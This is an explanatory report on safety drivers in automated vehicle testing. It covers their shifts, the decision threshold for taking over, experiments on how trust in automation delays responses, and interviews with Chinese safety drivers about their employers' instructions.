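# Safety drivers in automated vehicle testing: working conditions and the decision to take over

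## What safety drivers do and what decides when they take over

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in an automated vehicle under test, watches how it drives, and takes control when it makes a mistake or looks likely to make one. Developers need safety drivers because they test vehicles on public roads long before the vehicles can drive there unsupervised. The safety driver supervises the automated driving system, the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates without continuous human input. Most countries that regulate such tests require at least one human supervisor in each vehicle, as Chu, Zong and colleagues note in *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), an interview study with 26 safety drivers in China.

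Companies use different names for safety drivers, including vehicle operator, safety operator and test specialist. In a takeover, the driver takes control by braking, accelerating or steering, whether or not the system prompts it. A disengagement is any switching-off of automated driving, by the driver or the system, including the routine one at the end of a test. Some regulators define disengagement more narrowly. AVSC (2019), a best-practice document on test drivers from the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, avoids the term because of the confusion over its meaning.

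In the same car on the same street, one safety driver may brake at the first odd movement while another waits to see what the car does. Temperament explains some of the difference, but the employer's decisions can also affect when a driver takes over. The employer writes the instructions, sets the hours, decides whether anyone sits in the next seat, and tells the driver how good the software is.

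### A shift in the test car

Argo AI, a Pittsburgh developer financed by Ford and Volkswagen, is a useful example because it published its routine for safety drivers in some detail. The example is historical, since the two carmakers pulled out and ended the venture in October 2022 (Fortune, 2022).

The day began with a safety briefing, according to Argo AI (2021). Two employees then took the car out. Deadline Detroit's *When Autonomous Ford Testers in Detroit Grab the Wheel Back* (2019), which quotes the company's own account at length, reports that they went only into districts that colleagues had first driven manually to build three-dimensional maps. The crew drove manually between the garage and the test area, through school zones, and whenever an emergency vehicle came by with its lights flashing. The software drove the rest of the trip. One employee sat behind the wheel with hands hovering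 at eight and four o'clock, while the other monitored the software's performance and spoke up when a takeover was needed.

Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) found much the same arrangement at other companies. The driver kept a foot over the pedals while the second person annotated the drive on a laptop. They swapped jobs often, usually spending no more than about two hours at a time in the driver's seat. Crews in China varied more. Some of the drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed worked with one or more engineers aboard, and others drove alone.

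Taking control is physically easy. In Argo's cars, drivers could take over by tapping either pedal or gripping the wheel firmly. A yellow button on the console ended automated driving without stopping the car. A red button shut down the whole system and the powertrain, but no Argo driver had needed it as of June 2019.

The vehicle records every takeover, and the second crew member may write a note. At Argo, the driver also filed a summary after the shift and reported faults to an operations manager, who passed them to the engineers. The engineers then use counterfactual simulation, a computer replay of the takeover without the human input, to find out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

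*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, did this for its 2019 tests around Phoenix. Engineers loaded the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulation, together with its sensor recordings, and let the same version of the software drive on for a few seconds. The program checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. If it did, a second step followed, because the other road user had been reacting to the safety driver and might have reacted differently to the software. Suppose the system slows for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the safety driver presses the accelerator to keep up speed. The vehicle behind never had to slow down, so if the simulation only replays its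 recorded path, it hits the simulated car. A real driver would have braked, so Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions.

More than 99.9% of the disengagements ended without simulated contact. Waymo counted every disengagement, whatever the reason, and only a tiny fraction had to do with safety, so the figure doesn't show that nearly all takeovers were needless. When a replay exposed a weakness, the engineers used it to develop a fix, and they added each disengagement to a library of scenarios for testing later software. An employer can also check the safety driver's split-second judgement afterwards.

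### Systems that ask for help and systems that do not

The industry uses a scale from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For the safety driver, the difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters most. A Level 3 system drives the car under certain conditions and alerts the human to take over when it meets something it cannot handle. A Level 4 system is meant to reach a safe state without human help when it runs into difficulty, for instance by pulling over. Chu and colleagues found this difference in the Chinese test cars, but also found that neither kind could handle everything on a public road. At both levels, the driver's main duty was to judge whether the car could cope and to step in before harm occurred.

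The SAE levels describe the finished product, and a prototype may fall short of its level. It may fail to detect a stopped van, or detect it and plan badly. In either case no alarm sounds, because the system has not detected its own error. Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving safety, builds his classification of human roles around this point in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. He distinguishes supervisors, who must intervene "even if the vehicle does not ask for help", from people who answer when a vehicle requests a decision. By his definition, a safety driver is a supervisor whatever SAE level the developer claims for the car.

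This makes the task harder than it sounds. If a car is approaching that van at a steady speed, the software may be going to brake rather late, or it may not have detected the van at all. For the first second or two, both cases look the same to the driver. Only a mental model, the driver's own picture of what the system can do and how it will behave next, can help tell them apart. AVSC therefore gives the test driver two duties, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. If the system issued a takeover request, the driver would not have to anticipate the failure.

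*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) notes that research has covered mandatory takeovers extensively but voluntary ones hardly at all. In its own data, drivers' responses varied more when the takeover was voluntary. Findings about how people react to an alarm apply only partly to safety drivers.

### Early takeovers, late takeovers

The safety driver has to protect people and also help find out what the software does, and these duties conflict in a doubtful situation. Taking over early protects everyone on the street, but the test then doesn't show what the system would have done next. Waiting to find out leaves the driver less time to prevent a crash.

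Developers need to observe how a vehicle copes unaided if it is eventually to drive with nobody at the wheel. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey of testing methods, concludes that validation at Levels 4 and 5 should leave the driver out of the loop, and says that this makes validation on public roads dangerous. An undated blog essay, *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, also says plainly that road testing puts the public at risk, and treats the size of that risk as the real issue. It compares prototypes with teenage learners, whom society also allows on the road, at first with an adult beside them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a driving instructor is not usually asked to find out how the learner would have handled an emergency.

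Argo AI's president, Peter Rander, told Axios that its drivers followed a "no heroes" policy and had to learn that bad things happen when they give the car too much margin. In a published account quoted by Deadline Detroit, the company said it saw "no upside" in letting scenarios play out on the street, since engineers could play them forward in simulation. If the simulation works, drivers can always take over early without losing anything.

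Simulated replays are useful up to a point. Schwall and colleagues call theirs informative but not definitive, and warn that better models of human behaviour may change the simulated outcomes. A replay of a few seconds is credible because it requires few assumptions, but other people's reactions become hard to predict over longer stretches. If a developer lacks good simulation tools, or its engineers don't trust them, the temptation to let the car keep driving remains. Chu and colleagues heard from drivers whose companies wanted them to be slower to intervene, and from others whose companies wanted them to be quicker.

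### A threshold for taking over

The driver's choice has the form of a bet, and a simple rule from decision theory captures it. Let p be the chance, as the driver perceives it, that harm will follow if the car carries on. Let C_f be the cost to the driver of a needless takeover (a false alarm) and C_m the cost to the driver of a missed one. Taking over has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, because it is a mistake only if the car would have coped. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C_m. Taking over is the cheaper choice when

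p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f, which is the same as p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

The fraction on the right is the takeover threshold, which is how likely a dangerous outcome must seem before the driver takes control. If a needless takeover has a weight of 1 and a missed one has a weight of 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If the employer makes needless takeovers unpleasant, with a reprimand or a spoilt test run that the driver must explain, and their weight rises to 10, the threshold becomes 10/109, or about 9%. The driver then waits until danger seems about nine times as likely as before.

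These numbers are invented, and real drivers do not calculate, but the rule shows which factors raise or lower the threshold for taking over. For example, the threshold depends only on how bad an accident is for the driver relative to a needless takeover. A company that punishes both ten times as hard leaves the threshold unchanged (10 against 990 is still 1%), though it presumably makes the job more unpleasant.

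The driver weighs the personal consequences of a needless takeover against those of a missed one. A very low threshold for taking over would suit a pedestrian, who is barely affected by a needless takeover but may be killed if the driver misses a necessary one. The threshold that suits the driver depends on how the employer treats each mistake.

The rule assumes that a takeover always prevents the harm, but a panicked swerve may not. C_f also covers more than discipline from the office, since braking hard for no reason can cause the vehicle behind to hit the test car. Most importantly, the rule treats the decision as a single moment, whereas a driver can wait and learn more. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of how people decide when an automated vehicle makes suggestions, makes a related criticism of earlier models, which concentrated on how well people steer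 after a takeover and neglected whether the decision was accurate. Waiting makes a safety driver's decision more accurate but leaves less road in which to act.

### What one second costs

The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when a takeover can still prevent harm. A test car at 40 mph travels 17.9 metres per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car covers 17.9 × 1.5 ≈ 27 m before braking starts and 17.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 23 m while braking, a total of about 50 m.

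Watching for one more second before reacting adds nearly 18 m to the stopping distance, bringing it to between 67 and 68 m. If the obstacle was 50 m away when the trouble began, a driver who reacted without that extra second stops just short of it, while the driver who waited has barely started to brake and hits it at about 35 mph.

If an obstacle is 60 m ahead, braking must begin within about 2.1 seconds. Reaction takes 1.5 seconds of that, which leaves the safety driver a little over half a second to decide whether to take over.

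The assumed 1.5 seconds lies between two averages given in a review of 100 articles. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) calculates a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, and cites an average of 2.72 seconds across published studies. At 2.72 seconds, the car in the example would need about 72 m to stop. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responses, so some takeovers take much longer than the average. The review measures takeover time from a request by the system. A safety driver's hands are already near the wheel, which should help, but without a request the driver must first notice that something is wrong, and times measured from a request do not include that step.

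A higher threshold for taking over leaves less road in which to stop. As the car approaches the van without slowing, the perceived chance of harm rises. Suppose, again with an invented number, that it doubles every 0.3 seconds. It then takes about one second to rise from 1% to 9%. Nobody told the driver to take a risk, but the reprimand raised the threshold. On these assumptions, the car therefore travels another 18 m before the driver takes over, and it hits the van at 35 mph instead of stopping short.

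### Three routes from the developer to the driver

A developer's expectations of its system can affect takeovers by influencing how willing and able the safety driver is to act and what the driver believes about the car.

Willingness is the threshold itself. Companies change it most directly through instructions, by telling drivers to hold back or to step in at the first doubt. They also change it through metrics. Argo told its drivers that a cautious specialist would have many voluntary disengagements, which makes frequent takeovers a sign of good work and C_f small. If a company expects its software to be nearly finished and counts interventions per mile to prove it, drivers have a reason to keep the number down even if no manager mentions it. Blame affects both sides of the fraction, since fear of punishment after a crash lowers the threshold and fear of looking jumpy in front of the engineers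 raises it.

A driver who is willing to brake at a suspicion of 1% may still fail to notice the danger. People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they monitor, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and experiments have measured how often they fail to respond at all. Hours, breaks and crew size therefore matter. Argo's drivers had to take at least 15 minutes off every two hours, could swap seats whenever they liked, and worked under a camera that tracked their gaze. Of these measures, a second person is the expensive one. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had one person aboard, while most companies used two, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Crash Highlights the Odd Job of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Driver* (2018). Richard Wallace of the Center for Automotive Research told the outlet that one person was "clearly cheaper". AVSC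 recommends at least two people during early-stage testing, but a developer can argue that its own testing is past that stage.

That argument can go badly wrong. AVSC warns that as failures become rarer, drivers must stay vigilant for longer stretches. Suppose a system fails dangerously once every 100 miles and its driver misses one failure in 10,000. That leaves one unprevented failure per million miles. An improved version fails only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver, less alert after long uneventful shifts, now misses one in 50. That leaves one unprevented failure per 500,000 miles, so the test is twice as dangerous even though the software fails a hundredth as often. These figures are made up, and the effect need not be so large. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that the case for a test programme's safety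 must therefore cover both the expected failures and how effective human supervisors will be given that pattern of failures. Cutting the crew because the car has improved is a mistake, at least until the car is very good.

A driver's beliefs about the car affect p, the perceived chance of harm. Consider a driver with a threshold of 1% who has heard that last night's update fixed the car's trouble with stopped vans. The driver sees one ahead, puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and waits, though the true figure may be 20%. This driver is alert, rested and willing to take over, so a longer break or a kinder manager would not have changed the outcome. Automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less because it has usually worked, produces the same error even when engineers have not announced a fix. AVSC wants companies to choose drivers who like new technology without being naive about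 it, and who expect failures during testing even after a long run without problems. Training can support that expectation by giving drivers direct experience of a fault. Rander told Axios that an instructor with a computer could make the steering wheel turn hard left without warning on the test track.

In practice, the routes overlap. A developer that believes its system is nearly ready may, in good faith, discourage interventions, stop assigning a second person to the car and praise the software to its drivers, all in the same month. The log of a late takeover will not show which of these caused the delay. A gaze camera can record whether the driver was looking at the road, but not what the driver expected the car to do.

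## Experiments on people who monitor automation

A gaze camera can show that a driver is watching the road, but a driver who sees a danger may still fail to act on it. Much research on supervised automation has assumed that watching is the hard part and that action will follow. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this assumption on 106 employees of Volvo Cars, where the researchers also worked. When drivers had to act to avoid a collision, more than a quarter failed to do so in time, although nearly all of those who failed had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds.

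### Half an hour behind a robot car

The drivers sat one at a time at the wheel of a Volvo SUV on a rural test track near Gothenburg. Special software steered the car and kept it at a constant distance behind a second Volvo, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. The researchers told the drivers to supervise the car throughout and said they could override it at any time by steering or braking.

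The car drove almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. The lead car then swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car, and the driver had about three seconds before reaching it. The driver could have seen the object earlier, when the car came over a crest about 11 seconds away from it and the object was in view for about three seconds before the lead car hid it again.

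In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and the car braked by itself at the last moment. Only one driver steered before the car braked. Eleven had at some point looked away from the road for more than eight seconds, and one had looked at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the object appeared. When the researchers then asked this driver to press the brake, the driver pressed the accelerator.

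In the other two experiments the car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the 76 drivers had to avoid the object themselves, but they had more help. If they looked away for too long, the instrument panel displayed a message to watch the road. Sixteen read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 took a half-hour class, which explained with videos that the system did not detect obstacles in the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Half of the 60 also got a reminder whenever their hands left the wheel for more than five seconds.

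| Preparation | Reminders | Object in the lane | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

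Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. None of the differences between the rows was statistically significant, and with so few people in each row, they could easily be chance. The reminders did improve attention, since none of the drivers in the first row ever looked away for more than eight seconds. The class was more disappointing, as 27% of the people who had learnt there that the car would not detect objects in the road still let it drive into one.

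### Seeing the object, trusting the car

The drivers mostly explained that they had expected the car to deal with the object. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver from the group with the manual had been about to steer, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

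These ratings are weak evidence on their own because the drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag has a reason to say that the car seemed trustworthy. The timing of the drivers' responses is harder to explain this way. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers and noted when each first looked surprised, put a hand on the wheel, steered and braked. They compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust with the 26 who reported low trust.

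Both groups first looked surprised at about the same point, typically 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. The low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, that difference is nearly 16 metres. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. Inattention alone does not seem to explain the difference between the groups, because the high-trust drivers as a group were no later to show surprise.

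Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how a belief could cause such a delay. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle grows in the driver's field of view, slowly at first and then very fast. A driver who expects to do the braking acts once this growth exceeds what seems normal, but one who expects the car to brake has a reason to wait longer, since the obstacle would grow that much even if the car were about to brake. If two drivers have the same takeover threshold and see the same bag at the same distance, the one who trusts the car perceives a smaller chance of harm.

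Inattention still played some part. Twenty-five of the high-trust drivers avoided the object, so high trust alone did not cause the crashes. Those 25 tended to look surprised earlier than the 21 who hit it, although the difference missed the researchers' strict significance level. In an earlier analysis of the same drives, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Among the drivers who had taken the class, 38% of those who crashed looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash.

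Some of these people looked up late, so it is not quite right to say that they all saw the danger and merely misjudged the car. Still, 75 of the 76 drivers were looking ahead with two seconds left, which was enough time to steer around the object, as the low-trust drivers showed. Most plausibly, trust first made it seem safe to look away and then made it seem reasonable to wait.

Another objection is that hitting a garbage bag on a test track does not matter much. Two of the five drivers who crashed in the group with the manual said they had decided not to intervene, and some pointed out that this was a controlled test in which a collision probably wasn't dangerous. The threshold for taking over is higher when a missed takeover would do little harm, which may be why these drivers waited. The results for the inflatable car count somewhat against this. It was a bigger and more alarming obstacle,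 yet 8 of 30 drivers hit it, almost the same proportion as the 13 of 46 who hit the bag. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since drivers could guess that nobody would let them run into a real car.

### Hands on the wheel

Keeping the driver's hands on the wheel did not shorten the delay, although it should have if the delay came from having to reach for the wheel. Nine of the 30 drivers with the hands-on-wheel reminder crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had taken the same class without it. The drivers with the reminder typically began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object and the others 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An experiment of this size could miss a modest benefit, but the drivers with the reminder did no better on either measure.

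Seven of the nine who crashed despite the reminder had their hands on the wheel. Among all 21 who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Having hands on the wheel shortens the reach by half a second, but this doesn't help a driver who has not decided to steer.

The result applies to failures in which the car keeps driving towards something it has not detected. Pipkorn and colleagues note that hands on the wheel might help when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver may then counter-steer by reflex. They also cite an experiment in which drivers who had ignored reminders to look ahead were required to put their hands on the wheel, which helped them correct a car drifting out of its lane. Argo AI's requirement that drivers keep their hands hovering near the wheel makes good sense as a precaution against a sudden swerve.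 With the undetected van, the driver's response depends heavily on when they stop expecting the car to brake.

### The better the automation, the harder the supervision

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the human operator to monitor it and step in when it fails, but long periods of passive monitoring prepare the operator poorly for stepping in. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes how operators know less about what the system is doing and lose some of their manual skill, then face a failure, often without warning, after the system has performed well for a long time. A more reliable system makes each of these problems worse, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

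Research outside driving supports the argument. Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work, which found that more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something went wrong. On the track, 72% of the drivers avoided the object, and Victor and colleagues say they did so easily. This suggests that people can sometimes supervise machines, although *Ironies of Automation* is often cited as though it proved that they cannot do so at all.

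The vigilance decrement grows with the time spent watching, while automation complacency grows as the system builds a good record. A quiet shift in a reliable test car produces both, so they are hard to separate in practice, but they call for different measures. A driver who has spent four hours correcting an error-prone prototype is tired but not complacent, and needs a break. A well-rested driver may still be complacent after a month of watching a car make no mistakes, and caffeine won't help much with that.

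The track experiments are better evidence of complacency than of the vigilance decrement. The first showed that drivers without reminders could become very inattentive, and in one case fall asleep, within half an hour. But it did not measure how their ability to notice hazards changed from minute to minute, and a 30-minute drive provides little evidence about how drivers perform at the end of a long shift.

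Comparing what the drivers had heard with what they had experienced can help explain complacency. Slides from SAE International (2018) on another experiment on driver expectations distinguish between direct expectations, which come from driving or owning a car, and indirect ones, which people form beforehand from sources such as news reports and blogs. Victor and colleagues had tried to set the indirect expectations with the class, but they conclude that the experience of a smooth drive may override such teaching. One driver trusted the car because it kept its lane well and stayed a steady distance from the car in front, although neither is evidence that it can detect a garbage bag.

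The group with the manual experienced a fault before they encountered the bag. Halfway through their drive, the car slowly drifted into the neighbouring lane, and it stayed out of its own lane for between 8 and 18 seconds if the driver did nothing. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. The drift may have helped a little, since the researchers did not run an otherwise identical group without it for comparison. It clearly didn't put everyone on their guard, perhaps because the car eventually corrected itself, which gave the drivers another reason to leave it alone.

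*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving-simulator study, found a similar delay when the hazards were pedestrians and other road events. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with the system on than when they drove manually, and had less time left before a collision. The study found a difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard in only one case, a pedestrian who did not step into the road, and treats it as possibly a chance result. Here too, the delay seems to have come more between looking and acting than before drivers looked.

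### What an alarm changes

Pipkorn and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo later repeated the scene with the inflatable car and gave some drivers an alarm. In their study, *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car with a second wheel and pedals, so the person in front believed it was driving itself. Thirty-three people could read or use a phone during the half-hour drive. The car then signalled them to take over, either 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach the inflatable car. They had to press two buttons to switch the automation off, after which a voice told them to drive.

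None of the 33 crashed. With the 18-second warning, people who had been free to read a magazine started braking earlier than those the researchers had told to watch the road, in some cases before the lead car had revealed the obstacle.

The comparison is between separate experiments, and the alarm not only drew attention to the road but also settled who was responsible. Once the automation was off, no driver could wonder whether the car was about to brake. Another 15 people drove with only adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. They got no takeover request, and none of them crashed either. If they had been as likely to crash as the supervising drivers who met the same inflatable car, the chance of all 15 avoiding a crash would have been only about 1%. Like the people who received an alarm, they were steering the car themselves when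 the obstacle appeared.

In Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), 17 drivers received a takeover request five or six seconds before the lead car revealed a road-work zone, and all of them got through without hitting a cone. On public roads, however, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a request, so a driver can have both hands on the wheel and the automation switched off without yet being fully aware of the traffic.

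Most of what researchers know about takeover times comes from experiments in which an alarm prompts the driver to take over. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) note that in a meta-analysis of 129 studies, 93% of the reported times followed a takeover request and 96% of the studies used a simulator. They had done such research themselves, and argue that the method is still used partly because it reliably produces data that are easy to publish.

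Pipkorn reports that earlier reviews found takeover times from 0.7 to 23.8 seconds. The times vary partly because some people had longer to respond than others. One review cited in Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment on early warnings found that takeovers were about 0.27 seconds slower for each additional second available. Engineers therefore can't treat takeover time as a fixed human reaction time when calculating whether a driver can respond before reaching an obstacle.

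The larger problem is what the clock leaves out. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) define takeover time as the time drivers need to regain control of the vehicle. When an alarm starts the clock, the driver already knows that something is wrong and that the car won't handle it. In a silent failure, the driver has to work out both. The delay is then the sum of three parts:

time to notice + time to stop expecting the car to cope + time to act

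An alarm shortens the first part and nearly eliminates the second. The second part can be roughly isolated in the track experiment without an alarm. The lead car swerved about three seconds before reaching the object. Low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.1 seconds after the swerve, and high-trust drivers after 1.9 seconds. Both groups had the same view and comparable cars, and the extra 0.8 seconds is consistent with the high-trust drivers believing that the car would act. The estimate is rough because the groups may have differed in other ways.

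An average response time also doesn't readily account for people who never respond. About half of the drivers who crashed had not begun to steer by the time of the collision, so they have no steering time. Leaving them out makes the average look reassuring because it covers only people who reacted. For a test programme, the proportion of drivers who do nothing matters at least as much as how quickly the others typically respond.

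Being ready at the controls shortens only the time a safety driver takes to act, and the 0.8-second delay among high-trust drivers on the track occurred at a different stage.

### From Volvo employees to safety drivers

Both Volvo experiments with the garbage bag or the inflatable car excluded test drivers and people who developed automated driving. The participants were ordinary drivers who had covered at least 5,000 km in the previous year and received at most half an hour of teaching, so applying the 28% to safety drivers would be a mistake. However, the participants worked for the company that made the car, and in that respect they resembled safety drivers more than a random sample would.

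Safety drivers may do better than the participants in these experiments, and the best reason to expect this is that safety drivers see the system fail. A driver whose car regularly brakes for shadows has little reason to rate their trust in it 6 out of 7, and no driver with low trust crashed on the track. Some of the drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed in China also said they paid closer attention than in ordinary driving. Selection and training should help too, particularly training in which the driver experiences a fault, since the classroom lesson did little to prevent crashes.

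Safety drivers, however, spend far longer with the system than participants in experiments do. The takeover experiments that de Winter and colleagues examined lasted 51 minutes on average, including practice, which left people little time to become drowsy. A safety driver may work with one version of the software for weeks. The trust that built up in 30 minutes on the track could grow over that period, especially on a route that the car handles well.

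The faults that safety drivers face are also less predictable. Pipkorn distinguishes system limitations, such as objects that the system was not designed to detect and that the manual mentions, from silent failures, in which the system does not work as its designers intended. The object on the track was a limitation, and the researchers had warned the drivers about it. Safety drivers have to watch for both kinds of fault, and nobody can brief them on a bug that the engineers have not found. An instructor can still teach them to treat every stationary object as one that the car may have missed.

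Records from real test cars show that safety drivers often act without an alarm. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements in the United States, which found that the human initiated three-quarters. However, these records cover only the occasions when somebody switched the automation off, so they cannot be used to count the times a driver should have intervened and didn't. They also include interventions that may have been unnecessary. In the track experiments, the researchers knew that every driver needed to act, so they could count those who failed to.

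The experiments provide much less evidence about how an employer influences the takeover threshold. Victor and colleagues varied the training, the reminders and the obstacle, but not the consequences of intervening. Participants who took the wheel needlessly did not have to explain a spoilt test run to an engineer, and those who waited too long hit a garbage bag. To measure the effect of an employer's instructions, an experiment would need two groups with the same car and training, one told to let the car try and the other to take over at the first doubt. It would then compare their needless takeovers as well as their crashes. Offering half of each group a bonus for uninterrupted miles would show whether pay works against the instructions.

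## Interviews with safety drivers at Chinese companies

Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers between March and July 2022 and heard that some companies in China told drivers to let the car try, while others told them to take over at the first doubt. Nobody had assigned these instructions at random or timed the takeovers that followed, as an experiment would, so we can't use the interviews to measure how much either instruction delays a takeover. They do help us understand what drivers think their employers want, and why drivers sometimes want something else.

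### The drivers and the interviews

The 26 drivers came from eight companies, and 11 of them had worked for more than one. Twenty-four were men. Seventeen still had the job and nine had left it, after from half a year to five and a half years. Nearly all had driven for a living before, most often for ride-hailing and other gig platforms, and they averaged 6.8 years of professional driving. Many had few other ways to earn money, so they had a lot to lose from dismissal. One said he wasn't sure what else he could do, and that the company's insurance and housing fund made the job much better than ride-hailing.

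Chu and colleagues found participants through professional communities, social media, personal contacts and referrals from other participants (snowball sampling). They sought out women and people from different companies, and stopped when further interviews no longer added much. Before the interviews, two of the researchers watched safety drivers at work, which helped them write the questions. Because of the pandemic, the interviews were online voice calls, in which two researchers spoke with one driver for about an hour. Two or three researchers then labelled the passages in each transcript by topic and grouped the labels into themes.

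Interviews with drivers recruited through referrals are useful for identifying the pressures they face, but don't reliably show how common those pressures are. People who refer one another may work for the same company and share the same grievances. The researchers also withheld company names to protect the participants, so readers can't tell whether similar complaints came from several companies or from one.

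### "Less sensitive to takeovers"

One driver said his company wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers", because a driver who steps in immediately never learns what the car was about to do. Another said his boss repeatedly told drivers to take over promptly when something felt wrong. The boss thought testing the car's limits risked the company's property and drivers' safety, and the interviewee said he and his colleagues rarely did it.

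Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to corporate strategy. They say companies that care most about efficient testing and good takeover data ask drivers to relax their criteria for taking over, while companies that put safety first ask for early takeovers. That's plausible, but software quality may explain some of the difference. A company whose car seldom does anything alarming can let its drivers wait longer before taking over. One participant had moved from a company whose cars often braked abruptly to one whose cars drove smoothly, and sensible managers at those two companies might well have given different instructions even if they cared equally about safety. The researchers also don't report how many drivers worked under each kind of instruction.

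Most drivers said they did what the company wanted as long as the risk was low, and saw this as part of doing the job properly. But one admitted that on an empty road he occasionally let a car that was behaving strangely carry on, out of curiosity, although he knew he shouldn't and that the system might record it. Other drivers took over because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users and they wanted to hide its weaknesses. An engineer who reads the log afterwards may mistake such a takeover for a response to danger.

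### In an emergency

Drivers said that company policy stopped mattering once they felt they were in danger. They thought of their own safety, the law and who would be liable, and they took the wheel. Twenty-one of the 26 said they preferred to be in control in a risky situation, even if the car's decision might be right. One said that even if the car had often been right and he had been wrong, "I would still choose to make it listen to me". Chu and colleagues describe these takeovers as instinctive rather than calculated, and contrast them with laboratory studies in which people under time pressure tended to accept an automated system's suggestion.

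A takeover threshold would also produce this pattern, without any switch from calculation to instinct. Suppose again that the company's instruction raises the driver's threshold from 1% to 9%. A driver who puts the chance of harm at 50% takes over at either threshold, and will truthfully say that the company's wishes made no difference. The instruction changes the decision only when the driver puts the chance of harm between 1% and 9%.

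Many emergencies pass through that range first, as the one with the undetected van did. If the driver follows the company's instruction at first and instinct only afterwards, some of the time available to take over is already gone, so it is little comfort that drivers ignore the company in emergencies. One participant said that in some unexpected situations it is too late to take over and nobody can change the outcome.

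People also do not always act as they say they would. The Volvo drivers who crashed despite their class might have answered very confidently if asked about it that morning. The 21 answers are likewise about a preference, and would be more convincing alongside recordings of the same people in traffic.

Strong distrust can also lead to mistakes, since a driver who always overrules the car will sometimes overrule a correct decision. Chu and colleagues worry about this and ask how a driver could judge in the time available whether the car is right. Their participants mostly couldn't, because they had no quick way to see what the car had decided or why.

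### A new car after every update

New drivers trained for a few weeks to several months. They learnt the controls, the rules of conduct and what to do after an accident, then practised beside a coach or senior driver, first on a test track and later on city streets. In one driver's group, the trainees had to pass three exams, and about half failed. The companies taught them little about how the software worked. One driver said his employer thought safe driving was enough and that teaching drivers the technology wasn't worth the effort.

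Chu and colleagues describe three stages in how a driver's mental model develops. Before starting the job, people got their ideas from the news and social media, and tended to trust the cars too much or too little. Training quickly corrected this. After that, drivers learnt mainly from experience, and one said it had taken him about a year to really get to know the car. Classroom knowledge was hard to use when drivers needed it. One participant's company had warned that the radar often missed low objects. He said it was tough to act on the warning when an obstacle suddenly appeared, but that he remembered it very well after one fright.

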